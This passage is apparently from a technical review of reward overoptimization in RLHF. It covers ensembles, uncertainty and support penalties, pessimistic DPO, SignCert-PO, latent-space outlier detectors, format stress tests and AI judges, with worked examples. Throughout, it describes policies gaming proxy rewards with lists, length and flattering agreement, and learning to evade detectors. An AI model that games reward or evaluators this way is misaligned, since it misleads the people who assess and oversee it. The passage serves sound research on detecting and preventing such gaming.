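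*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) shows two real outputs, an off-topic reply that only some of the reward models scored highly and a wordy, unresponsive one that all of them did. The paper also describes a technical problem with using the ensemble's lowest score as the reward. The usual training loss fixes only the gaps between scores for answers to the same prompt, so one model might score every answer to a prompt five points lower than the others do and always supply the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each labelled pair towards a sum of zero.

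Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in Gao and colleagues' gold-model setup, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of five proxies. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels at random, to imitate how often human labelers disagree. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, the gold score did not decline under the two pessimistic rewards, with or without flipped labels, but it declined under the mean when labels were flipped. Compared with the average single model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with flipped ones.

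Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The pessimistic rewards reduced the decline in gold score but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model required a penalty twenty times as strong, which lowered its gold score considerably. The spread among the models' scores helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean reward, but only about 20% when the policy trained on the variance-penalized reward.

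Random flips are a fairly easy test of the idea. The better answer still wins three-quarters of its comparisons, and the noise, unlike many human errors, doesn't favor a feature, such as length, that every model could learn to overrate.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference labels and reached a less favorable conclusion. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on fresh labels. For summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on the best of 16 candidate answers more than half the time.

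Varying the pretraining of an ensemble's members helped more than varying only their fine-tuning. In best-of-n sampling for summaries, those chosen by a single reward model beat the unoptimized policy's in 85.3% of comparisons on average. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 90.0% for one whose members were pretrained separately. In reinforcement learning, the evaluation score fell most often with single models and least often with separately pretrained ensembles. Most developers can't afford to pretrain a language model five times, so they would usually have to use an ensemble with shared pretraining.

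Even in the stronger kind of ensemble, the individual models shared some errors. After training against it, about half of the assistant's answers contained a list, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the labelled data. Summaries doubled in length. A policy trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which left fewer chances for mistakes. In each case, the individual models showed the same tendency as the ensemble.

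Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse answers, but underestimate it far from the training data. For example, labelers preferred slightly longer summaries. Every model learned that preference from the same labels and extended it to lengths the labels didn't cover.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theorem that fits this account. As an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it converges to the best policy for the members' average reward. This is also the best policy for the gold reward if the members' errors average out to zero, but any bias they share remains. In the example above, a fourth model that scores the off-topic answer at −0.2 would lower that answer's mean to 0.85, below the good answer's mean. The padded list would still rank first if the fourth model also scored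 it highly.

### Uncertainty from a single reward model

An ensemble is expensive because every member has to score every output during training. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty from one reward model instead. The model's last layer turns a prompt and answer into a list of numbers e, called an embedding, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. Zhang and colleagues define the uncertainty as

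U = b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), with M = aI + Σ eᵢeᵢᵀ,

where the sum runs over all the labelled answers, I is the identity matrix, a is a small constant, and b grows with the confidence that developers want.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for directness and one for list formatting. If a = 1 and the labelled data contains 99 direct answers with embedding (1, 0) and three lists with embedding (0, 1), then M has 100 and 4 on its diagonal. A new direct answer has an uncertainty of 0.1b, a new list has 0.5b, and a more extreme list with embedding (0, 3) has 1.5b. Unlike an ensemble's spread, this measure always grows as an output moves farther in the same direction.

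The theorem behind the formula shows that, with high probability, the reward model's error on any answer is at most U plus a constant. It assumes that the network is infinitely wide and that the true reward is a weighted sum of the same embedding's features, plus a bounded remainder. The reward model may therefore have the wrong weights, but its embedding must already represent whatever people care about. Eisenstein and colleagues object that a measure like this covers only uncertainty from having too few labels, not uncertainty about what pretraining taught the model to represent.

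M adds up the embeddings of the labelled answers but doesn't record which answers won. If labelers judged a thousand lists and got most of them wrong in the same direction, the uncertainty about lists would still be very low.

Zhang and colleagues argue that subtracting U from each output's reward is too cautious. Their method, AdvPO, finds the single set of reward weights, within the range the theorem allows, that makes the whole policy look worst, and trains the policy to do well even under those weights. If g is the average embedding of the policy's answers minus that of some reference answers, the penalty is b√(gᵀM⁻¹g). For example, suppose half the policy's answers have embedding (0, 1), half have (0, −1), and the reference average is (0, 0). Penalizing each answer separately gives an average penalty of 0.5b. AdvPO's penalty is zero, because a mistaken weight on lists that overrates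 one half must underrate the other half by the same amount.

In a comparison that combined GPT-4 judgments with human labeling, AdvPO's answers beat ordinary PPO's 31% of the time on a dialogue dataset, lost 20% of the time, and tied the rest. On Reddit summaries, they won 75% and lost 18%. Much of the lead on summaries came from the reference answers AdvPO used, since it shrank from 57 points to 16 when PPO received the same references. Good reference answers already contain information about true quality, because someone has to have written or approved them.

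### Penalizing text unlike the labelled data

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, try to keep the policy to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, rather than estimate how wrong the reward is. Their reward model has a second output that predicts which token (a word or part of a word) would come next in the labelled answers. The predicted probability of token a after text s is π_D(a|s). A token counts as supported if this probability is above zero. Because a neural network never outputs exactly zero, their main experiments use a threshold of 0.0001 instead.

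Training then uses a modified estimate of Q(s, a), the reward that the policy can expect after adding token a to text s:

- if a is supported, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the average Q of the next token);
- if a is unsupported, Q(s, a) = Q_min, the lowest value possible.

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, which is zero until the answer ends, and γ is a discount factor. The policy learns to avoid unsupported tokens, while the values of supported tokens stay the same for any policy that already avoids unsupported ones. Dai and colleagues proved that, under exact optimization, each step improves the policy until it is the best, according to the reward model, of all policies that use only supported tokens. This guarantee applies to the true metric only if the reward model is accurate on supported text.

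Across three PPO runs, proxies agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of comparisons that involved fully supported answers, but on only 58% to 62% of the others. The share of unsupported answers grew during training. The support test therefore identifies outputs on which the reward model is less reliable, but the reward model is still wrong about a quarter of the time on outputs that pass.

In gold-model experiments with three proxy sizes, the gold score kept rising under Dai and colleagues' method, BSPO, while most of the other methods overoptimized. Another method, Moskovitz and colleagues' constrained training, held the proxy reward near its threshold as intended, but the gold score kept changing. In a separate test on human-style preference data, with GPT-4o as the judge, BSPO's answers beat the starting model's 57.5% of the time after 79 training steps and 61.5% after 158. Over the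 same steps, the win rate fell from 53.2% to 51.8% for a worst-case ensemble and from 50.8% to 46.8% for ordinary PPO.

BSPO probably wouldn't have stopped the growth of lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment. Lists appear in 8% of the labelled answers, far above a threshold of one in 10,000, so nearly every token of a list would count as supported. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a well-trained reward model, and that a prompt unlike those in the labelled data may have no supported answer.

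### Training directly on preference labels

Removing the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. DPO does without one and minimizes the loss

−log σ( λ log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − λ log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] ),

where y⁺ is again the preferred answer and λ is the strength of the implied KL penalty. This loss treats λ log[π(y)/π₀(y)] as the answer's reward, so the policy contains a reward model of its own.

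*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of overoptimization. A model can give a good, a fair or a bad answer, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The base policy gives them 45%, 45% and 10% of the time, for an average reward of 0.675. The only training label is a preference for the good answer over the fair one. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the fair answer has probability zero, however the policy divides the rest between the other two. A policy that gives the good answer half the time and the bad answer half the time therefore minimizes the loss, but its average true reward is 0.5, lower than before training.

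Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite Rafailov and colleagues (2024) as evidence that policies can exploit DPO's implied reward too. In their own run on Reddit summaries, DPO's win rate against human-written summaries peaked at 52.3% and ended at 49.2%, a much smaller fall than they saw in reinforcement learning. Dai and colleagues prefer to call DPO's problem overfitting, because the policy never explores new outputs for a reward model to score. Although the two problems differ, a developer faces the same difficulty with both, since the training loss keeps improving after the true score has started to fall.

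Liu and colleagues' remedy starts from a pessimistic objective, in which the policy has to do well under a reward model chosen by an imaginary adversary. The adversary wants the policy's answers to score badly relative to some baseline answers, but it incurs a penalty for contradicting the preference labels. It can therefore lower the scores of answers that the labels don't cover, such as the bad answer in the example, with almost no penalty.

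This sounds hard to compute, but it simplifies in three steps. Liu and colleagues first prove that the order can be reversed, so that the adversary picks a reward and the policy responds. For any given reward r, the best response under a KL penalty is the formula from the three-answer example, π(y) proportional to π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/λ). Solving that for r and substituting it back leaves a loss with only the policy in it:

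DPO loss − w × λ × (the average of log π(y) over the baseline answers),

where w is the adversary's weight on making the policy look bad. The added term is the ordinary loss for imitating the baseline answers, which can simply be the preferred answers in the labelled data. In the example, it rewards the policy for raising the probability of the good answer, so any positive w leads to a policy that always gives it. If the labeler had mistakenly picked the fair answer, the same loss would lead to a policy that always gives that one.

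The trained policy is guaranteed to fall short of any chosen policy by at most an amount that grows as C²√(K/N). Here N is the number of labels, K measures the complexity of the possible reward models, and C measures how poorly the labels cover the chosen policy's answers. Quadrupling the number of labels halves the bound, but doubling C requires 16 times as many labels to keep the bound the same. As with Huang and colleagues' chi-squared version of DPO, the policy can match only answers that the labels cover well.

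When Dai and colleagues trained DPO with and without the added loss, the loss modestly raised DPO's win rate against the starting model, from 65.9% to 70.6%. BSPO still beat DPO with the added loss about 70% of the time.

### Checking the sign of each update

Ono and colleagues' method, SignCert-PO, needs only the reward model, not an ensemble or the labelled data. It works with algorithms that draw a group of answers to each prompt and compute each answer's advantage, Aⱼ, which is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so an error that flips the sign pushes the policy the wrong way.

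The method asks how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to flip each sign. If hⱼ is the input to that layer for answer j and h̄ is the group's average, the smallest such change has size

Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖.

SignCert-PO multiplies each answer's advantage by 1 − ε/Δⱼ. Suppose ε = 0.1 and two answers both have an advantage of 0.5. The first is at distance 2 from the group's average, so its Δ is 0.5/2 = 0.25 and its advantage is multiplied by 0.6. The second is at distance 10, so its Δ is 0.5/10 = 0.05 and its advantage is multiplied by −1, which reverses the update. The method sets ε as a quantile of Δ within each batch, so a quantile of 0.4 reverses the updates for 40% of the answers.

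The formula for Δ is exact, but it shows only that a small change to the last layer wouldn't flip the sign. The sign could still be wrong, and a smaller change across the whole model could flip it. No coverage assumption is needed because the formula gives no guarantee about the true reward.

Ono and colleagues compared SignCert-PO with the earlier methods. The table shows how often a gold model preferred each policy's answers to reference answers at the end of training.

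| Method | Summaries, 1B model | Summaries, 1.5B model | Instructions, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 37.8% |
| KL penalty only | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% |
| Variance-penalized ensemble | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.3% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 31.3% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 36.0% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% |

No method did best in every case. The ensemble did worse than no training on the first task, which seems to conflict with Coste and colleagues' results. To keep the total size similar, its three members were smaller than the reward model used by the other methods, but full-sized members did no better. Ono and colleagues had to write their own versions of BSPO and AdvPO, so those two methods may have performed worse than they could have.

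SignCert-PO finished 39 points ahead of the KL penalty on the first task, but the KL penalty's win rate had peaked at 55.8% during training before falling to 21.0%. A developer who stopped at that peak would have finished only about 4 points behind SignCert-PO. Most of SignCert-PO's benefit therefore came from avoiding the decline, which is what a developer without true scores needs most, and only a little came from reaching a better policy.

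Part of the method's success comes from giving less weight to answers with rewards close to the group's average. A version that did this but ignored the distances scored 54.3%.

### Where the gold scores came in

Nearly all of these methods have a setting for how much caution to apply, and researchers usually chose it by looking at gold scores.

Ono and colleagues are the most explicit about tuning on the gold metric. For every method they compared, they chose the settings with the highest gold win rate on the evaluation prompts themselves, which probably inflates every method's win rate a little. They tried six quantiles for SignCert-PO, four penalty budgets for AdvPO and three support thresholds for BSPO. They didn't use gold scores to choose a final checkpoint, because they fixed the number of training steps for each model in advance.

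Coste and colleagues also ran a fixed number of steps, 3,000 for the main reinforcement-learning experiments. In their main comparison, they chose the KL penalty that gave each method the best final gold score, and in best-of-n they used c = 0.5 because it performed best. The worst-case rule has no c to choose, and many values of c worked well, so a developer who guessed c might do nearly as well. Guessing the KL penalty is a bigger concern, because in Ono and colleagues' tests with a penalty strength of 0.001, the gold score collapsed even with SignCert-PO.

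Dai and colleagues used one threshold in their main experiments and give no rule for choosing it. When they compared five thresholds using gold scores, the three from one in 10,000 to one in a million all worked, while the highest and lowest slowed progress. That hundredfold range is wide enough to hit easily, but they needed gold scores to find it. Zhang and colleagues don't explain in their main text how they set b or picked the final checkpoint. The weight w in Liu and colleagues' loss makes no difference in the three-answer example, but on real data it has to balance two competing aims.

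Eisenstein and colleagues come closest to testing these methods without tuning on the true metric. They trained for a fixed number of steps at a range of KL penalties and reported all the results, rather than using the evaluation scores to select one. A developer would still have to choose one of those policies. A held-out judge could help, but one trained on the same labels as the reward model is likely to miss the errors that matter. In their experiments, they measured less overoptimization when the evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same labels than when it was a language model that hadn't been trained on them.

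### Which errors preference labels can reveal

Pessimism works best against errors caused by missing labels. In the three-answer example, suppose the labels compare A with B but never include C, so a support rule excludes C. Full optimization then ends at A, with a true score of 0.9 in both worlds. In the bad-C world, that beats the 0.862 available from the ideal KL penalty, and nobody has to find a stopping point. In the good-C world, excluding C lowers the score by 0.05, because C is the best answer. The rule can't distinguish the two worlds any better than the proxy score can, so it excludes C in both. This is the safer choice, but it lowers the true score whenever an excluded answer is better than those that remain.

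An ensemble might not exclude C. It catches an error only if its members disagree, so it can catch errors caused by a particular random seed but not those that every member learned from the same data. Measures of distance from the labelled data catch some of these shared errors once they become extreme, provided that the change affects the embedding or the token probabilities. A summary of twice the usual length may not be caught this way, because it may consist entirely of ordinary sentences. Other signals inside the reward model may or may not reveal such a shift.

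An error in the labels can't be detected from those labels alone. If labelers often compare A with C and consistently prefer C in the bad-C world, every reward model in an ensemble will score C above A, C will count as supported, and the true score will fall to 0.4 under full optimization. Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who approved more wrong answers after the model's training than before it, would have supplied labels of this kind. More labels from the same people would make the problem worse, because each one reduces the measured uncertainty and weakens the penalty.

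## Can overoptimization be detected from the model's internals or its response to altered inputs?

Developers can detect some overoptimization without true scores, because it often produces unusual answers that are repetitive, evasive or full of needless formatting. The detectors in this section rarely catch bad answers that look ordinary, and researchers have mostly used human labels or GPT-4's judgements to set or check these detectors. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained small agents with models that score individual steps, and named detecting overoptimization without measuring success rates as an open problem.

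A detector's task is easier than a reward model's, because it only has to flag that something has gone wrong. EvalStop uses an evaluation score to do this. The detectors below instead use numbers inside the reward model, or changes in the proxy score when someone alters the answer.

### A reward model with a bottleneck

To keep a reward model from relying on features such as length, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, make it pay for the information it uses. It scores an answer in three steps:

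1. A language model reads the prompt and answer and produces a mean m and a standard deviation s for each of 128 numbers.
2. The reward model draws each number from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. The resulting list, v, is the answer's position in what researchers call the latent space.
3. A small network turns v into a reward.

The aim is to maximize I(V; Y) − β × I(X; V | Y), where I is mutual information, X is the labelled pair of answers, V is their latent positions, Y is the label, and β here sets the price of information. Neither quantity is practical to compute exactly, so training uses a bound. It adds β times a KL divergence to the usual preference loss, which for each number is

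½(m² + s² − 1 − log s²).

A number with m = 0 and s = 1 for every answer has no penalty, but it is pure noise. One with m = 2 and s = 0.5 has a penalty of about 2.3, which adds 0.23 to the loss at β = 0.1. Training keeps such a number only if it reduces the label-prediction loss by more than 0.23. The numbers can still encode length if it predicts the labels well enough, though policies trained on InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than those trained on an ordinary reward model.

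In gold-model experiments, the gold score kept rising when the policy trained on InfoRM, even with 25% of the labels flipped, but fell when it trained on an ordinary reward model. InfoRM can also be used only to monitor a policy that trains on some other reward. To test this, Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to identify overoptimized answers, then compared their positions in InfoRM's latent space with those of the base policy's answers. On 16 datasets, the overoptimized answers tended to lie far outside the base policy's cluster.

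This is probably because the penalty on information packs familiar answers into a compact region, so an answer that earns its reward in an unfamiliar way falls outside it. An ordinary reward model's latent space is more spread out, and outliers there did not reliably indicate overoptimization.

### From outliers to a stopping rule

The 2024 detector groups the policy's answers into clusters and measures the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest base-policy answer. It multiplies each distance by the number of answers in the cluster and adds up the results to get an index. In one run against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700. The stopping rule ends training when the latest change in the index is more than 10 times the average of all earlier changes.

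This rule works better for a sudden collapse than for a slow decline. If the changes grow steadily (1, 2, 3 and so on), the latest is always twice the earlier average, so the rule never stops the run. If each change is double the one before, the rule stops the run at the eleventh check, when the latest change is 1,024 times the first.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the index with a statistical test. They measure how far an answer lies from the base policy's answers by its Mahalanobis distance,

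D = √[ (v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ) ],

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the base policy's latent positions. This distance counts a shift relative to the normal variation in its direction. A shift of 0.5 adds little where base-policy answers have a standard deviation of 1, but amounts to five standard deviations where theirs is 0.1. Ordinary straight-line distance, which the earlier index used, left good and overoptimized answers heavily overlapping in their comparison.

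If the base policy's positions are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution. When each position has 128 numbers, D² averages 128 and exceeds 168 for 1% of base-policy answers. The Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP) is the share of a policy's answers whose D² exceeds a cut-off such as 168. With that cut-off, an unchanged policy should have a MOP of about 1%.

When four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters were trained against ordinary reward models, MOP stayed low at first and later rose sharply. Miao and colleagues used MOP to decide when to stop training one of the four, Llama2-7B. GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy to one trained to the end and to one trained with a KL penalty.

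MOP can respond weakly to a change in a single feature because it tests all 128 numbers together. If one number were independent of the others and training shifted it alone by three standard deviations in every answer, MOP would rise only from 1% to about 4%.

### Feeding the policy's hidden states to the reward model

The policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text, may also contain information about quality. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* that two answers with the same preference label had more similar hidden states in the deeper layers than two answers with different labels.

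R2M gives the policy's last-layer hidden states to the reward model through a small added network. The reward model relies mainly on its original features at first and gradually gives the hidden states more weight. After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, treats them as a labelled pair instead of collecting new human labels, and retrains only the added network and the scoring layer. An extra loss term widens the score differences within each group of answers.

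With an 8-billion-parameter policy, R2M raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark for chat models, from 30.2% to 38.2%. The reward model's accuracy on a test set of preference labels rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. The hidden states seem to help, since replacing them with random noise reduced the win rate to 26.4%.

But R2M is meant to reduce overoptimization and doesn't signal when it is happening. It also builds its new training pairs from the reward model's own scores. In the bad-C world, answer C has the highest proxy score, so R2M would initially label C the winner whenever it appeared in a group. The hidden states might eventually correct this error, or the updates might reinforce it. Huang and colleagues infer resistance to overoptimization from good final results at a higher KL divergence, but the true score could still have peaked earlier.

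### Altering the answer

A stress test doesn't need access to either model's internals. If an answer's high score depends on its bullet points, the score should fall when someone rewrites the bullets as paragraphs with the same meaning. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) presents a measurement based on this idea.

For each answer, they produce five versions with a different format and the same content. They also produce five versions that keep the format but paraphrase the content or extract its key information. Automatic checks compare the meaning of each version with the original. Δ_format is the original's score minus the average score of the reformatted versions, and Δ_content is the same difference for the reworded ones. The test statistic is

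G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that avoids division by zero. A value of G above a threshold τ, usually 0.6, is a sign that the score depends too much on format.

In one of their examples, the AI judge rated a clear summary 8.1 out of 10 and people rated it 7.9. Its Δ_format was 0.08 and its Δ_content was 0.15, so G is 0.35 and the test passes it. The judge gave a repetitive summary with many bullets and headers 8.2, but people gave it only 5.1. Its Δ_format was 0.31 and its Δ_content was −0.12, so G is about 1.6 and the test flags it.

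Akter and colleagues state that G always lies between 0 and 1, but this example shows that it doesn't when Δ_content is negative. If Δ_content had been −0.40, G would have been about −3.4 and the summary would have passed the test. A developer would do better to compare the two differences directly.

### Does sensitivity to format imply a gap from the true metric?

Akter and colleagues also give a theorem that connects G to the true metric. Suppose reformatting changes an answer's true quality H by at most δ, and the automatic checks make no mistakes. The theorem states that if G > τ, the proxy score J exceeds the true quality by at least

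τ/(1 − τ) × Δ_content − δ.

Rearranging G > τ gives Δ_format > τ/(1 − τ) × Δ_content. The reformatted version is almost equally good, so Δ_format is a gain in proxy score with almost no gain in quality.

The last step holds only if the proxy doesn't underrate the reformatted version, an assumption missing from the theorem. Suppose an answer has a true quality of 0.8 in either format, and the proxy gives it 0.8 with bullets and 0.5 without. Then Δ_format is 0.3. If Δ_content is 0.1, G is 0.75, and the theorem implies a gap of at least 0.15 between proxy and truth. The actual gap is zero, because the proxy scores the bulleted answer correctly and underrates only the version without bullets.

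We can draw the weaker conclusion that J − H is at least Δ_format − δ larger for the original than for the reformatted version. This supports using the test to find exploitable preferences in a proxy, but it doesn't show that a particular answer is overrated.

Even with the missing assumption added, the guarantee is modest. At τ = 0.6 the multiplier is 1.5, and δ may be as large as 0.15. At that value of δ, the bound is positive only if Δ_content exceeds 0.1. For the repetitive summary, Δ_content is negative, so the bound is uninformative.

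### Where true labels enter

The stress test's best-known results come from combining it with other detectors, some of which use true scores. Akter and colleagues tested a combined system in 15 simulated reinforcement learning environments, using 2,156 episodes labelled by experts. 78.4% of the system's flags were correct (precision), and it caught 81.7% of the bad episodes (recall). But two of its six detectors compare the proxy reward with the true reward, which is available in a simulator but usually not elsewhere.

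For language models, the paper reports 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall on 1,200 examples labelled by people. Those figures match its results for summaries scored by GPT-4, the best of eight combinations of task and judge. Elsewhere it reports 71.7% precision and 75.2% recall for the full system, which combines the stress test with a check on reasoning and a tracker of the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores.

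The system's warning came a median of three checkpoints before people preferred the policy's answers less than half the time. This warning seems to have come from the correlation tracker, which raised an alarm at the fourth of ten checkpoints with GPT-4 as judge and at the third with Llama-3-70B. The researchers say monitoring needs no more human labels after calibration, but updating a correlation with human scores requires new human scores. The three-checkpoint warning is therefore not evidence that the stress test alone can give early warning.

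| Detector | How researchers set the alarm | What they checked it against |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster index (2024) | Change above 10 times the earlier average, chosen empirically | GPT-4's labels |
| MOP (2025) | Cut-off for a single answer from the base policy's own answers | GPT-4's labels and preferences |
| Stress test | Value of τ that worked best on human labels | Human labels |
| Correlation tracker | Two standard deviations above the average of a calibration period | Human labels |

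MOP comes closest to providing a threshold without labels, because its cut-off for counting an answer as an outlier depends only on the base policy. Developers still have to decide what share of answers must be outliers before they stop a run, and Miao and colleagues give no general value for this.

They also used MOP to choose InfoRM's settings. When β was below 0.1, MOP rose sharply late in training, and at 0.1 or above it stayed low. GPT-4's preferences also favoured 0.1. But MOP would be lowest if the policy never changed, so it can be used to detect a setting that isn't cautious enough, but not one that is too cautious. The researchers therefore chose the smallest β that kept MOP low.

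The stress test's human labels may be reusable, because thresholds set for Llama-3-8B worked about as well for Mistral-7B and Qwen-2-7B without retuning. Akter and colleagues also tried a threshold that needs no labels, the 90th percentile of recent values, and it did nearly as well as the fixed one. In a stable run, though, this rule flags about a tenth of the answers even if all of them are good.

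### False alarms over a long run

A detector that is usually right at one checkpoint can still stop many healthy runs. Suppose it raises an alarm when a noisy signal is two standard deviations above its usual mean. If the noise is normally distributed and independent across checks, the chance of a false alarm is 2.3% at each check, and the chance of at least one in K checks is 1 − (1 − 0.023)ᴷ.

| Checks in the run | Stop at the first alarm | Stop after two alarms in a row |
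|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 37% | 1% |
| 100 | 90% | 5% |

Requiring two alarms in a row, like EvalStop's two drops, delays detection by one check but prevents most false alarms, unless errors persist between checks.

The correlation tracker also estimates what is normal from only the first five checkpoints. With so few values, the average chance of a false alarm is about 7% per check under the same assumptions, so 20 further checks would produce about 1.4 false alarms.

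MOP can avoid most random false alarms by pooling many answers. Among 1,000 independent answers from an unchanged policy, about 10 should be outliers. An alarm set at 23 outliers would go off in only about 3% of runs with 100 checks, but would almost always go off if the expected number rose to 40. The harder problem is that training is supposed to change the policy. A policy that learns a good kind of answer the base policy rarely gave may also produce outliers, and pooling more answers won't remove that false alarm.

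The reliability of a flag on an individual answer depends on how common bad answers are. The stress-test system wrongly flags about 6.2% of good answers. If 17% of answers are bad, as in the labelled data, about 72% of its flags are correct. If 1% are bad, as might be true early in training, only about 11% of its flags are correct.

### Errors that look ordinary

To test the assumption that bad outputs look unusual, Akter and colleagues collected 150 examples each of three types of error that don't depend on format. The stress test alone caught 14% of confident false statements, 12% of answers that flattered the user by agreeing, and 18% of invented citations, compared with 76% of format-dependent errors. The full system caught 71% to 75% of the three types, largely because the correlation tracker had access to human scores.

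InfoRM's detectors have not had an equally hard test. The instructions to GPT-4 list three signs of overoptimization: severe repetition, needless refusal and straying from the question. A fluent, relevant but false answer has none of them. Miao and colleagues also used GPT-4 to compare the final policies, so both sets of results could omit an error that GPT-4 tends to miss. The InfoRM experiments do not show whether the wrong answers that Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted would be outliers.

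Better statistics can't fully solve this, as the three-answer example shows. The answers' latent positions and the scores of their altered versions are the same whether C is good or bad, so a detector raises an alarm in both cases or in neither. If C looks like any other answer, the detector won't raise an alarm at all. Even if it recognizes every C as unusual, developers need true values to know what share of C should stop the run.

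### Putting the detector into the reward

Developers who have a detector may want to train the policy to avoid triggering it. Miao and colleagues do this by subtracting γD from the reward, where γ controls how heavily the distance D is penalized. They show that this is a form of pessimism when the reward model is linear in its features. It resembles Zhang and colleagues' uncertainty penalty, but uses the base policy's answers instead of the labelled ones.

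GPT-4 preferred Llama2-7B's responses more often when the penalty was added to InfoRM. On prompts that test harmlessness, it chose the model trained with the penalty 39% of the time and the model trained with InfoRM alone 16% of the time. On prompts that test helpfulness, the penalty won 57% of comparisons with a KL penalty and lost 13%.

MOP also stayed low, but this is weak evidence once the penalty is in use, because training directly reduces the distance that MOP measures. The policy can still exploit any error that doesn't increase the distance, and it can also exploit errors that do if the extra reward exceeds the added penalty. With 128 numbers and γ = 0.1, moving from a typical distance of 11.3 to the outlier cut-off of 13 lowers the reward by only about 0.17.

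Akter and colleagues also let their detectors influence training. When the system detected a problem, they cut the scores of the flagged outputs by 20%, switched judges at random or filtered the data. The human win rate rose from 52.1% to 60.4%. In separate tests, the stress test's precision fell to 65.9% when someone who knew how the detector worked deliberately tried to evade it. Training can have a similar effect without that knowledge, because it makes outputs that earn a high reward and avoid the penalty more common.

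A developer can keep a second detector out of the reward and use it only to decide when to stop training. It will be more informative if it measures something different from the first detector, since a second measure of distance in the same latent space would probably miss the same errors.

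## Can an AI judge or the model's own agreement replace the true metric?

An AI judge can show when the true score peaks during training only if its errors differ from the reward model's. A model's agreement with itself is a weaker substitute, because it can't distinguish a correct answer from a mistake the model makes often. Developers still use AI judges to decide when to stop training or to supply the reward. They have also used self-agreement to make large gains in mathematics without outside labels, by rewarding each answer that matches the model's most common one.

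### A judge that only decides when to stop

A held-out judge works like a validation set because the policy isn't trained directly on its scores. But the policy can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, and if the judge makes the same errors, its scores will keep rising too.

Suppose that after t units of training the true score has risen by t − t²/10, and that the reward model overrates the policy's answers by t²/10. The proxy score then rises by t, while the true score peaks at t = 5. The gain measured by a held-out judge with a fraction s of the reward model's error is t − (1 − s)t²/10, which peaks at t = 5/(1 − s).

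| Share of the reward model's error that the judge also makes | Where the judge's score peaks | True gain at that point, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | t = 5 | 100% |
| 10% | t = 5.6 | 99% |
| 25% | t = 6.7 | 89% |
| 50% | t = 10 | 0% |
| 75% | t = 20 | −800% |

A small overlap costs almost nothing, but with an overlap of one half, the developers stop only when all of the improvement has gone.

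Independent errors do much less harm. Suppose a judge picks the worse of two answers 30% of the time, at random. If the policy's answers are better than the base policy's in 60% of comparisons, the judge will prefer them in 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 54%. The win rate it reports is always 0.3 plus 0.4 times the true one, so both peak at the same checkpoint. Developers need about six times as many comparisons to see the peak equally clearly, but AI comparisons are cheap. This judge would be more useful than one that is right 90% of the time but makes its mistakes on the answers that the reward model overrates.

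Combining several judges also works only if their errors are independent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula for the accuracy of a majority vote among N independent voters who are each right with probability p:

Σ (N choose k) pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k larger than N/2.

If each judge is right 70% of the time and the judges err independently, a majority vote of five is right 84% of the time and a majority vote of 25 is right 98% of the time. If all the judges make the same mistakes, a panel of any size is right only 70% of the time.

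Real judges seem to share many of their errors. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik compared five judge models from four companies. All five had a style bias, mostly in favor of formatted text over plain prose. Their length biases differed more. Three preferred longer answers, one preferred shorter ones and one was nearly neutral. A mixed panel could therefore cancel some of the length bias but would keep most of the formatting bias, which is the sort of preference that a policy learns to exploit.

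In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) found a similar overlap on factual questions. They had judges from four laboratories grade short answers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

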